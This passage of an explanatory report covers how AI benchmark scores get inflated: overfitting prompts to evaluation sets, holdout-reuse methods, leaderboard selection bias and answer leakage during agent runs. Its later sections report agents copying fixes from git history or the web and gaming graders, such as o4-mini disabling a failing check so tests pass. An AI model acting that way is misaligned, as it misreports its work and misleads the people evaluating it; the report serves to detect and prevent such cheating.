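The rules are stricter for successes that may be spurious, such as a wrong answer that the grader accepted. METR recommends altering and rerunning such a task only if there is a clear bug or if a new human attempt shows that the task has become much easier. It worried that developers might explain away evidence of a dangerous ability. For the same reason, it treats a substantial drop in the score after exclusions and reruns as a sign of manipulation. A company advertising its model has the opposite incentive, so repairs that raised the score deserve the most scrutiny.

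METR had not tested the full procedure or shown that the three kinds of failure are natural groups. It warns that the method can overstate ability if evaluators wrongly label failures as spurious, and understate it if they miss failures that were easy to fix. Reading every failed run also takes a lot of work, although METR hoped a small, experienced team could finish within a month.

METR also measured how much its own elicitation work improved its agents. It used a mixed collection of new tasks because it had looked at its existing tasks while developing the harness, so part of the measured gain on those could have come from fitting the harness to them. METR still thought its estimate might be too high, because it may have chosen new tasks near the limit of what the best GPT-4 agents could do, where a small improvement in an agent makes the most difference.

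### Guidance from government bodies

AISI wrote its protocol so that experiments by different teams could be compared. Under it, researchers set a baseline, decide what kind of analysis they will do and run a pilot. They then try to test every prompting technique that could help, fix glaring failures and check that the model is using its tools properly. They also avoid data leakage and share negative results so that colleagues do not repeat the work. AISI treats the more intuitive parts of the craft as still-developing norms.

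NAAIMES gives the clearest rule on separating the problems. It calls tuning on the data used for the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends three separate sets: two to five problems for manual experiments, 70–80% of the problems for tuning, and 20–30% for the final evaluation. For details, it refers readers to AISI's protocol.

For a benchmark of 500 problems, that would leave 100 to 150 for the evaluation. At a score of 60%, the 95% interval would be about ±8 to ±10 points, compared with ±4.8 if the evaluator used 100 problems for calibration and kept 400. But the larger calibration set would let her reliably detect differences of 6 or 7 points between two prompts, instead of 12. This split suits a team that is studying how best to elicit a model's abilities, but it is a poor choice for an evaluator who will compare three or four prompts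 by hand and mainly needs a precise score. NAAIMES describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of problems matters more.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released the first draft of its guidance, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers the whole process, from choosing a benchmark to reporting the result. Its term for elicitation is "performance optimisation". NAAIMES took three test-design principles from the draft: results should be comparable, conditions should resemble real use, and costs should be under control. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft also identifies internet access as an especially important choice because it can introduce contamination.

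The documents differ most on what evaluators may do after the evaluation begins. METR details which failures they may repair and even count as successes. NAAIMES tells evaluators not to look at the evaluation set during tuning, but it expects problems to turn up in the run itself. It asks evaluators to document each problem, consider rerunning the affected part and record what they changed. METR's categories could help them decide consistently when to rerun.

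### Under-elicitation and overfitting in safety tests

In safety testing, too little elicitation can be dangerous. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as training with five to twenty times as much compute would. If an evaluator misses a gain that large, a developer may release a model that a skilled user could use to cause harm with a better prompt or harness. Tuning on the evaluation set causes the opposite error, making the model look more capable than it is.

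Tolerating that second error may be reasonable, because a false alarm may delay a release or lead to unnecessary safeguards, but a missed capability could contribute to a catastrophe. Malicious users can also spend months adapting a harness to one target, so a prompt tuned to a specific task may realistically represent what they would do. If a model stays below the danger threshold even after the evaluator has tuned on the test tasks, it would probably score even lower on new tasks of the same kind.

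A score from tuning on the evaluation set is not a dependable upper limit. Fox and colleagues' optimiser had a budget under which its best approach could not succeed. An evaluator who set a similar budget while tuning on the evaluation set could overfit to the problems and still miss most of the model's ability. METR also warns that a harness fitted too closely to its development tasks may do worse on others.

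The comparison with a malicious user also has limits. Such a user can rehearse against a target, but usually has no answer key for scoring hundreds of attempts. Some of the gain from tuning on the evaluation set is luck on those particular problems, which would not help anyone attack a new target. Because the gain also varies between models and teams, a rise in the score from one model to the next could reflect more tuning rather than more ability.

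An evaluator can usually avoid both errors by putting as much effort as she likes into the calibration set, measuring the result on separate problems, and then adding a safety margin for improvements that others might find. Readers can see the size of that margin and argue about it, whereas nobody can tell how much of a contaminated score is inflation. METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically, and a second team can test that declaration by trying to find one.

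Overfitting is easiest to justify when few suitable tasks exist and the evaluator only needs to show that the model is below a threshold. She could then tune on all the tasks, provided she has tried strong methods and describes the score as a deliberately generous estimate. The same score would not be good evidence that a model is above the threshold.

### How small calibration sets mislead

Researchers raised this problem before automatic prompt optimisers became common. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) examined claims that a model could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. They pointed out that earlier researchers had often chosen the prompts using many more labelled examples, so the models had benefited from much more data than the claims suggested. When Perez and colleagues chose prompts using only the few examples available, those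 prompts performed on average only slightly better than randomly chosen ones.

Prompts that score the same on a small calibration set can perform differently on held-out examples. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, used an optimiser to improve the prompts for a panel of three language-model agents that decide whether a source supports a claim. Two of the resulting sets of prompts each got 16 of 24 development examples right, one more than the original prompts. On 120 held-out examples, one set scored 59.17% and the other 50.83%, which was below the original prompts' 53.33%.

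A difference of 8.34 points would be only two examples in a set of 24, which chance can easily hide. On the held-out set it was ten examples, and the better version solved everything the worse one did. If the two were equally good, a split of ten to none would occur only about once in 500 comparisons. But this pair was the best and worst of the seven alternatives Ji tested, so the real difference may be smaller.

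The evidence that the better version improved on the original is weaker. It corrected seven of the original's errors and introduced no new ones, but the result was no longer statistically significant after Ji adjusted for testing seven alternatives. Repeated runs of the original prompts also varied by about 3.3 points. On a second set of 120 examples, the gain was 5 points. Ji calls the new prompts promising but exploratory.

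Fox and colleagues planned for this problem by dividing their consultations into 45 for learning, 20 for deciding which prompts to keep and 47 for a single final test. The optimiser's new prompt improved one judge by 5.2 points on the 20 consultations, measured by how often the judge scored a flawed note below the intact version. On the 47 held-out consultations, the new prompt did 2.3 points worse than the original (95% interval −7.4 to +2.7). For a second judge, a new prompt passed the test the researchers had set in advance but gained only 0.4 points on the held-out consultations.

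The first gain was weak evidence that the new prompt was better. The new prompt won eight comparisons and lost three, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance almost a quarter of the time if the two prompts were equally good. The optimiser kept the new prompt because its score was higher.

Error rates can be just as misleading. In an earlier search, Fox and colleagues' winning prompt wrongly flagged two of 22 intact development notes, or 9.1%, but on other notes the rate was 21.9%. The Wilson interval for two out of 22 runs from about 3% to 28%, which includes the higher rate. Twenty-two notes were too few to support a promise that the false-alarm rate would stay below 10%.

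Some gains carry over to new problems. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) examines 17 prompts that an optimiser had edited. On average, accuracy rose by 7.9 points on the validation problems and 5.2 points on the test problems, so about two-thirds of the gain carried over. Of the 12 prompts that improved on validation, nine also improved on the test, and the other three each got one fewer test example right. The optimiser had used the validation problems for feedback as well as for measuring progress, which probably explains part of the gap. An optimiser with that kind of access can also copy the problems into the prompt, so it is worth searching the final prompt for text from the calibration set.

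A small set can also be enough to find a large and general improvement. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) describes a search that chose prompts for a research agent using 24 tasks. On 500 tasks about other topics, the chosen prompts scored 0.781 on average, compared with 0.702 for the original prompts. Part of the improvement came from better citations, which are useful whatever the topic. The gain on the 24 tasks was larger, an overestimate that the researchers attribute to selecting prompts on a small sample with a noisy grader.

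The largest reversal appears in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), which compares two optimisers, GEPA and SkillOpt, on two models. In one of the eight runs, SkillOpt gained 15.6 points on the HotpotQA problems it used to select prompts, but the new prompt lowered the F1 score on held-out problems by 3.2 points. F1 gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one. The gains from both GEPA runs on mathematics problems carried over to the test.

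An optimiser's apparent gain also depends on the starting prompt. In a pilot for the same study, the researchers began with a prompt they had carefully tuned by hand. GEPA searched for almost ten hours and returned that same prompt, while SkillOpt rejected all 20 candidate edits. The researchers then switched to minimal starting prompts for the main study. A large gain may therefore mean only that the starting prompt was poor.

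Harnesses can overfit in the same way. An evaluator might adjust a retry rule, a tool description or a time limit until an agent passes the calibration tasks, and some of those changes may help only on those tasks. *ClawProBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, treats the model and its harness as a single system. Its plan for public results would tie each score to the exact harness version, tool definitions, prompt, and retry and timeout rules. A label on each submission would also show whether the team had tuned its prompts on the development tasks or seen the benchmark itself.

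## How often the evaluation set can be used

An evaluator can run one frozen prompt on the evaluation set and report the score without doing any damage. But if she sees a score of 61, changes the prompt and runs the set again, design contamination may make the second score too high, even if she hasn't read any of the problems. A "look" here means any result from the evaluation set that could influence a later choice. Each look makes the set less useful, by an amount that depends on the number of problems in the set and how much she learns from the look.

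### Reporting the best of several prompts

Suppose a researcher has 20 prompts, and with any of them the model would solve 60% of an unlimited supply of similar problems. She tests them all on the same 500 problems and reports the best score. Each score is 60 plus a sampling error, with a standard error of 2.2 points, and the prompt with the largest positive error gets the highest score. The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so she should expect a best score of about 64.1, or 4.1 points too high. In about 40% of such experiments (1 − 0.975²⁰), the usual 95% interval around the best score would lie entirely above the true 60%.

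The errors are not really independent, because every prompt faces the same problems. If the set happens to be easy, all the scores rise together, and this shared luck does not help one prompt beat another. If the errors of any two prompts have a correlation of ρ, selection acts only on the remaining part, and the expected bias is

m × √(p(1 − p)/n) × √(1 − ρ),

where m is the average largest value among k draws from a standard normal distribution, p is the true accuracy and n is the number of problems. With ρ = 0.7, the bias for 20 prompts falls to 2.2 points. At 60% accuracy, this correlation means that two prompts get different results on about 14% of the problems, so she can estimate ρ from the calibration set.

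The table shows how far the best score exceeds the truth on average, in percentage points.

| Prompts tried | 500 problems, independent errors | 500 problems, ρ = 0.7 | 50 problems, independent errors | 50 problems, ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 5.9 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 10.7 | 5.8 |
| 20 | 4.1 | 2.2 | 12.9 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 17.4 | 9.5 |

The size of the set affects the bias more than the number of prompts does. Trying 100 prompts instead of 20 increases it by about a third, while using 50 problems instead of 500 more than triples it.

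If the prompts differ in true accuracy, part of the top-scoring prompt's lead is real. Suppose their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2.2 points, the same as the independent sampling errors. The top-scoring prompt of 20 would then score about 5.8 points above the average prompt, half from higher true accuracy and half from luck. The same bias arises when a team reports the best of several harness settings, model versions or repeated runs.

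### How error grows with repeated use

If the evaluator writes all her prompts before seeing any result, testing more of them costs little. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, set out the standard argument. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that a single score on n problems is off by more than ε. The chance that any of k scores is off by that much is at most k times as large, or 2k·exp(−2ε²n). If she accepts a risk δ of such an error, the margin is

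ε = √(ln(2k/δ)/(2n)),

which grows like the square root of (log k)/n. On 500 problems with a 5% risk, the margin is 6.1 points for one prompt, 8.2 for 20 and 10.3 for 1,000. These margins are wider than the usual intervals because the inequality holds for any true accuracy.

The argument no longer works as it stands once she writes prompts in response to scores. A score on 500 problems can take 501 values, so after one look she might write any of 501 second prompts, and the bound has to cover them all. After ten looks, there are 501¹⁰ possible sequences of scores. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) expresses this in bits: if b bits can describe everything the analyst has learned from the set, the limit on the chance of error grows by a factor of at most 2ᵇ. An exact score on 500 problems carries about nine bits, and a yes-or-no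 answer carries one. By this formula, the margin for a prompt written after ten exact scores is 25.7 points, compared with 10.3 after ten yes-or-no answers.

In the worst case, the error grows like the square root of k/n. Blum and Hardt demonstrate this with an attack on a leaderboard that ranks answers to yes-or-no problems:

1. Submit k answer sheets filled in at random.
2. Keep the sheets that score better than 50%.
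3. Submit a final sheet with the majority answer of the kept sheets to each problem.

Each kept sheet agrees with the hidden key slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. On 500 problems, the final sheet would score about 60% after 100 random sheets and about 71% after 500. On any other problems it would still score 50%. A prompt optimiser with access to evaluation scores could also overfit to the evaluation set, although a prompt gives it far less freedom than choosing every answer separately.

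### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm, Thresholdout, that lets an analyst consult a held-out set many times. A program holds the evaluation set and answers her questions, such as "how accurate is this prompt?" In the terms used here, it works as follows:

1. Choose a threshold, such as four percentage points, and a budget B. Add a little random noise to the threshold.
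2. For each prompt, calculate the score on the calibration set and on the evaluation set.
3. If the two scores differ by less than the threshold, after adding fresh noise, return the calibration score.
4. Otherwise, return the evaluation score with noise added, reduce the budget by one and draw new noise for the threshold.
5. Stop answering when the budget reaches zero.

When the two scores agree, the analyst learns only that they agree. She learns more when she has overfitted to the calibration set, but each time this happens it uses up part of the budget. The method guarantees that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the truth until the budget runs out. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of evaluation problems, but *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of failures, or "bad" hypotheses, the method can handle grows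 only quadratically.

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on 20,000 artificial examples with random labels, half for training and half held out. Each example had 10,000 attributes, none of them related to the label, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. The simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. With an ordinary held-out set, this classifier appeared to be over 63% accurate. With Thresholdout, the classifier did not overfit to the held-out half, and the reported accuracy was a valid estimate. In a second test, where 20 attributes were related to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

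The formal guarantee is of little use for a benchmark of 500 problems, because with the theorem's constants it would take more than four million evaluation problems to answer 20 questions to within five points, with a 5% risk of error and a budget of one. The experiment used looser settings than the proof requires. An evaluator can still use the idea of checking only whether the two scores agree.

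### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, solves an easier problem. It tracks only the best score so far and does not estimate the accuracy of every submission:

1. Choose a step size, such as two percentage points.
2. Score each new submission on the hidden problems.
3. If it beats the best released score by more than the step, release its score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step. This becomes the new best.
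4. Otherwise, show the previous best score again.

The best score can rise only a limited number of times, so a participant learns little about the hidden answers even from thousands of submissions. With a suitable step, the error in the best score after k submissions on n problems is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), however the participant chooses the submissions. No method can guarantee an error of lower order than √(log k/n). Here too the constants are large. For 20 submissions on 500 problems, the guaranteed margin would be about 40 points or more.

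A second version automatically sets the step to one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the current best. If two prompts disagree on 20% of 500 problems, the new one has to score about two percentage points higher. When Blum and Hardt attacked this version with random answer sheets, its error stayed within the range expected from that many random submissions, while the leaderboard of Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, became strongly biased. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition and got almost the same ranking as the original.

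Later work found weaknesses. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a vulnerability that causes severe overfitting when the set is small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of problems the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant controls. A team whose members use the set separately and then share their results creates the same problem.

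### Why heavy reuse has often done little harm

Researchers had tuned image classifiers on the same two benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for almost a decade when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for both in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, including the image sources and the instructions for the people choosing images. Accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test set. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, chance could explain only about one point of the ImageNet drop.

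Recht and colleagues argue that most of this drop has a cause other than overfitting. Later models came from more rounds of tuning on the old test sets. If that tuning had inflated their scores, they should have lost more than earlier models on the new sets. Instead, the ranking hardly changed, and each extra point on the old set went with about 1.7 extra points on the new set for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 slope is probably steep partly because the best models were already close to 100% on the old set, but the gains on the new sets showed no sign of fading.

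The new images were probably just harder. Recht and colleagues built three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of candidates, differing in how consistently human workers had matched each image to its label. On the set most similar to the original in this respect, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original. It was 3.2 points lower on a more strictly selected set and 2.1 points higher on the images that workers matched to their labels most often. The experiment does not rule out overfitting that lowered every model's new score by about the same amount.

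Kaggle provides a cleaner test because it randomly divides each competition's test problems into a public and a private part. Entrants see only their public score until the competition ends, when the private score decides the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores across 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. It found little sign of substantial overfitting in the classification competitions. Among the top submissions, where overfitting should be worst, any effect was typically below one percentage point of accuracy.

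Some overfitting was still detectable in several large competitions, where gaps between public and private scores were larger than a random split alone would produce, most of all among the top 10% of submissions. In a contest to identify signs of the Higgs boson in particle-physics data, the team leading the public ranking fell to eighth in the private one. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team had tuned its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on Kaggle competitions, scores the agents against the private leaderboard because submissions sometimes overfit to the public one.

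The results are mild partly because competing models make similar mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6, so luck had less effect on which model scored best. By the standard calculation, researchers could test 257,397 models on ImageNet's 50,000 images and be 95% confident that every score was within one percentage point of the truth. Accounting for similarity raises this number about fourfold. Both figures assume that nobody chose a model in response to earlier scores.

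Researchers' habits may also help. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who check only whether a new model clearly beats the previous best are in effect running the Ladder themselves.

These findings offer limited reassurance to someone with a few hundred problems. The four largest accuracy competitions in the Kaggle study had public test sets of about 3,000 to more than 500,000 examples. Roelofs and colleagues set aside three competitions as outliers, one because its public set had only 90 examples and another because its roughly 4,000 examples came from seven people. Many language-model benchmarks are closer to these outliers in size or in the number of independent sources. An evaluator who reads the failures on her evaluation set also learns far more about it than Kaggle entrants, who saw only a score.

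### Private variants on a public leaderboard

Best-of-k selection caused a public controversy in 2025 over Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The leaderboard computes each model's score from these votes, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies could test several unreleased variants privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. They counted 27 private variants that Meta tested shortly before releasing Llama 4.

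To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of their own model, Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. The researchers also simulated the gain from testing many variants, but the paper reports the result inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

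Arena, the leaderboard's operator, replied that a policy published in March 2024 let any company test as many variants as its capacity allowed. It argued that the scores of the identical copies differed by no more than the expected noise. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objected that the simulation drew scores from a normal distribution with an arbitrary spread and did not separate luck from real differences between variants. Arena considers helping a company find its best model part of a benchmark's job. Its own simulation, based on real votes, put the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

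The number of votes explains much of this disagreement. If errors are independent, the best of 50 identical variants scores on average 2.25 standard errors too high, so Arena's 11 points implies a standard error of about 5. The identical copies had standard errors of about 11, and at that level the best of 50 would gain about 25 points. Both sides can therefore be right about the copies, because a gap of 17 points is ordinary noise and a company that published only the higher score would still benefit from it.

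Arena also stressed that votes keep arriving after a model's release, so the bias fades. This is an advantage over a fixed benchmark, where running the winner again on the same problems leaves the bias in place. Arena promised that if a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, the released model's score would be marked as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. A score based only on those fresh votes would contain no selection bias, whereas adding them to the old votes would only dilute the bias.

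Fresh votes do not reveal the scores of variants a company left unpublished. The software developer Simon Willison criticised Arena's first response for not addressing this, since selective publication rewards companies for gaming the ranking and hides how well their other models did. Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score permanently and limiting the number of private variants, for example to three at a time.

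The published score may also be for a different model from the one people can use. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters. Arena then added the publicly released version to the leaderboard.

Private testing gives companies data as well as scores. When Singh and colleagues tested three variants instead of one, the share of user prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, and its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge, so the result may not apply to human votes. The result is still evidence that models can learn the kinds of prompts a leaderboard uses.

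### A budget of looks

It is safest to use the evaluation set only once, with the frozen prompt. If the calibration set cannot separate the leading candidate prompts, the evaluator can test up to three of them on an evaluation set of 500 problems and accept a bias of one to two points from choosing among them. With 50 problems the bias would be three to six points, so she should pick one candidate in advance, at random if necessary. She can also test several prompts without bias if she decides which prompt's score to report before she sees any results.

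A researcher who has to use the evaluation problems to choose among many prompts should split the problems in half, choose a prompt on one half, and report its score on the other. With 500 problems, this widens the interval around the score from ±4.3 to ±6.1 points, but it removes the selection bias.

For work that continues over months, a colleague or a program should hold the evaluation set and return as little information as possible. A suitable question is whether the new prompt beats the current one by at least two standard errors of their difference. The evaluator sets the number of questions beforehand and logs each one. The log has to cover everyone who shares results, including later projects, because a colleague who remembers which prompt scored best can use that information in the next round. If a prompt is copied from a team that tuned it on the same benchmark, that team's evaluations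 count as uses of the set too.

An evaluator who needs to investigate failures can open a small random sample of families, move them to the calibration set and keep the rest sealed.

An evaluation set is used up when its budget of uses runs out or when prompt writers have seen much of its content. It can then serve as calibration material, but the next score requires another set. It is best to prepare that set at the start by randomly dividing the evaluation problems into sealed batches. With 400 problems, two batches of 200 would each give an interval of ±6.8 points, compared with ±4.8 for the full set. Waiting is risky because even a careful reconstruction years later can produce a harder test, as Recht and colleagues found. They note that a second test set, drawn from the same pool as the first and kept hidden for years, would have avoided this problem.

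When she opens a new batch, she should run both the tuned prompt and an old baseline that nobody tuned on the previous set. If both scores fall by about the same amount, the new problems are probably harder. If only the tuned prompt's score falls, overuse of the previous set is the more likely cause. With 200 problems per batch, the change in a single prompt's score has a margin of error of almost ten points either way, so this comparison can reveal only severe overuse.

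## Keeping answers out of reach during the test

An evaluator can seal the evaluation set, freeze the prompt and run it only once, and still report an inflated score if the model finds the answers during the run. This is run-time leakage, the "acquired" type in Angulo and colleagues' taxonomy. It affects only models with tools, since a model that just reads a question and writes a reply cannot look up the answers.

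### Answers in a project's history

Researchers have measured this leakage most carefully in SWE-bench and its successors, whose tasks are real bugs from open-source projects. The benchmark's builders restore each project to the commit, or saved version, just before its developers fixed the bug. Git, which stores these versions, may still hold the later commits, and everyday Git commands will display them.

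*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes a run in which the researchers left the full commit history in place. The task was to fix a bug in bluemonday, a package that removes dangerous code from web content. Before editing anything, the agent looked for the original fix by searching the history once for the bug report's number, and it opened the commit it found.

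Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, measured how much such lookups raise scores on SWE-Bench-Pro, a set of 731 tasks. They compared each model's score in the official containers (packaged test environments) with its score in copies that had the same files but no later commits.

| Model | Official containers | Cleaned containers | Change |
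|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 56.6% | −3.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.8% | 43.4% | −14.4 |
| Opus 4.6 | 57.5% | 50.6% | −6.9 |
| Opus 4.5 | 54.6% | 53.7% | −0.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0% | 54.5% | +0.5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 53.7% | 50.0% | −3.7 |

The leak was large enough to change the ranking. Opus 4.6 led Opus 4.5 by 2.9 points in the official containers but trailed it by 3.1 in the cleaned ones. Qwen3-Coder Next was level with Opus 4.6 in the official containers and seven points behind it in the cleaned ones. Each score has a margin of error of about 1.6 points, so changes of less than about two points may be chance. Gupta and colleagues give 6.9 points as the largest inflation, but in their results Qwen3-Coder Next's score was inflated by twice that.

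They also counted the solved tasks in which the agent had displayed the exact commit that fixed the bug. For Opus 4.6, these were 4.7% of all tasks, less than its 6.9-point drop. The count misses cases where the agent saw the fix another way, such as by opening a nearby commit with the same change. For GPT-5.4, the figure was 5.3%, more than its 3.3-point drop, probably because the model could have solved some of those tasks without help. An evaluator therefore has to rerun the tasks with the leak closed to measure the inflation, because counting leaks can understate or overstate it.

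A prompt can make the leak much worse. With the ordinary prompt, Qwen3.6 27B scored 49.7% in the cleaned containers and 51.4% in the official ones. When Gupta and colleagues told it to inspect a file's history before editing it, its score in the official containers rose to 66.8%. Reading the history is sensible advice for a programmer, and an evaluator could easily discover this prompt while tuning on a calibration set with the same flaw. The gain would then carry over to the evaluation set and look like successful elicitation.

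### Answers on the web

Search agents can find the benchmark itself. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested such agents on three question-answering benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), SimpleQA and GPQA. For about 3% of the questions, the agents found a copy of the dataset, with answers, on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. Even if that means 15 percentage points, blocking the site would lower the score on a whole benchmark by only about half a point (0.03 × 15). Further tests suggested that Hugging Face was not the only source of leaks.

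Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, sorted what agents retrieved into search results whose addresses point to a benchmark, pages that contain the question without the answer, and pages that contain both. They ran Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent whose searches and page visits they could inspect, on six sets of medical questions. A language model then judged whether each retrieved text revealed the answer.

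The agent retrieved the answer to 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, an older and widely copied benchmark, but to only about 1% of those in the newer MedXpertQA. On MedMCQA, it got about 95% of the leaked questions right and 85% of the others. If the two groups were equally hard, the leak added about 2.5 points to its score.

The paper's headline figure, inflation of up to 4% on 149 biology and chemistry questions from HLE, is less certain. It matches the gap between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 for which no search result pointed to a benchmark (20.8%). But the researchers detected a leaked answer for only three of the 149 questions, so copying probably added no more than two points. The agent may have scored lower on the 77 questions simply because they were harder.

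Frequent leaks do not always inflate scores much. Gemini Deep Research, a commercial agent, visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another medical benchmark. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so search can have added only about two points.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, searched its past test records for similar behaviour. Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that models used solutions they had looked up in at least 0.3% of attempts on Cybench and 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified. Cybench is a set of hacking challenges in which a model has to find a secret string called a flag. CAISI identified three attempts in which GPT-5 found the flag or a walkthrough online, and one in which o3 did. Most of the other models never succeeded this way, so the 0.3% average understates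 the rate for GPT-5. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice found the fix in a newer version of the software, which it could download because CAISI had left the internet open for installing packages.

CAISI also found a leak that needed no internet access. Someone had accidentally left a Cybench solution in a configuration file, and agents discovered it.

These rates come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and CAISI treats them as lower bounds. A correction dated March 6, 2026, in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives more recent figures for BrowseComp, a benchmark that tests how well agents find information on the web. An improved detection system flagged 11 problems that a multi-agent version of the model had solved in unintended ways. After Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, the model still solved eight of them, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.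 Anthropic also found three such problems in the best single-agent run and marked them wrong, which lowered that score from 83.97% to 83.73%. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same review lowered that model's scores slightly more, from 74.72% to 74.01% for a single agent and from 82.62% to 82.07% for multiple agents.

Corrections of this size are smaller than the sampling error on BrowseComp. They matter mainly when two systems are almost tied, whereas the history leak in SWE-Bench-Pro was large enough to mislead someone choosing between models.

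### Tampering with the grader

An agent can also earn a pass without obtaining the answer. CAISI calls this grader gaming and calls the leaks described above solution contamination. Angulo and colleagues distinguish the two by whether the agent's action changes what it knows about the answer or how the scorer treats an answer the agent already has.

In one SWE-bench task, for example, a check in the software failed under certain conditions. The model o4-mini disabled the check instead of repairing the fault, and the tests passed. It had not looked up the developers' fix, so removing the version history would have made no difference. The remedy is a better grader, such as one with extra tests that the agent cannot see. But an agent that copies the correct fix will pass even a perfect grader.

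Some cases involve both leaked answers and grader gaming. An agent might read the expected outputs in a test file and then write code that returns those values. CAISI counts such test-specific code as grader gaming. Recording both faults is more useful to someone repairing the benchmark than choosing one label, because hiding the test file and adding new test values would each help.

Grader gaming can also be the larger problem. On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, which asks agents to exploit known software vulnerabilities, 4.8% of attempts succeeded by crashing the target server without exploiting the intended vulnerability.

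### Cleaning the environment

Before the run, the evaluator removes everything from the test environment that contains or points to an answer, including solution files, old logs, configuration files and later versions of the code. For a coding task, she can delete the project's history and start a new one containing only the buggy version. The researchers who studied the bluemonday bug do this by default. This method is simple and thorough, but it removes older commits that a programmer would use to find out why the code is written as it is. Gupta and colleagues instead removed only what came after the starting commit. This is more realistic but easier to get wrong, because branches, tags and Git's internal records can keep later commits available.

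*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) shows how an incomplete cleanup can go unnoticed. The software that built the environments for SWE-bench Multilingual removed later commits from Python projects but not from projects in other languages. The researchers compared eight models on the benchmark's 300 tasks before and after fixing this. No model scored higher afterwards, although if the fix had no effect, chance alone should have raised some scores. Opus 4.7's score fell by 8 points and Kimi 2.6's by 5.

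After cleaning an environment, the evaluator should test it with the agent's permissions. She can try to open the commit that fixed the bug and search every file for the reference answer. A script can do this for hundreds of tasks, but someone has to write it for each benchmark and rerun it whenever the environments change.

Forbidding certain commands is a cruder alternative. In *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026), the researchers banned two Git commands that display history. Where they couldn't disable these commands, they counted any successful run that used them as a failure. This rule fails even an agent that looked only at harmless older commits, and can miss one that reaches the fix with a different command.

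### Restricting the network

Cleaning the files does not help if the agent can download the same fix from the web, so the evaluator has to prevent that too. Cutting the internet connection is the simplest way to do so and suits most coding tasks. CAISI says in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that it is moving its coding tests fully offline. For an offline test, the evaluator has to install all the necessary software in advance. Some tasks also lose information, because bug reports may link to web pages or images that the agent can no longer open.

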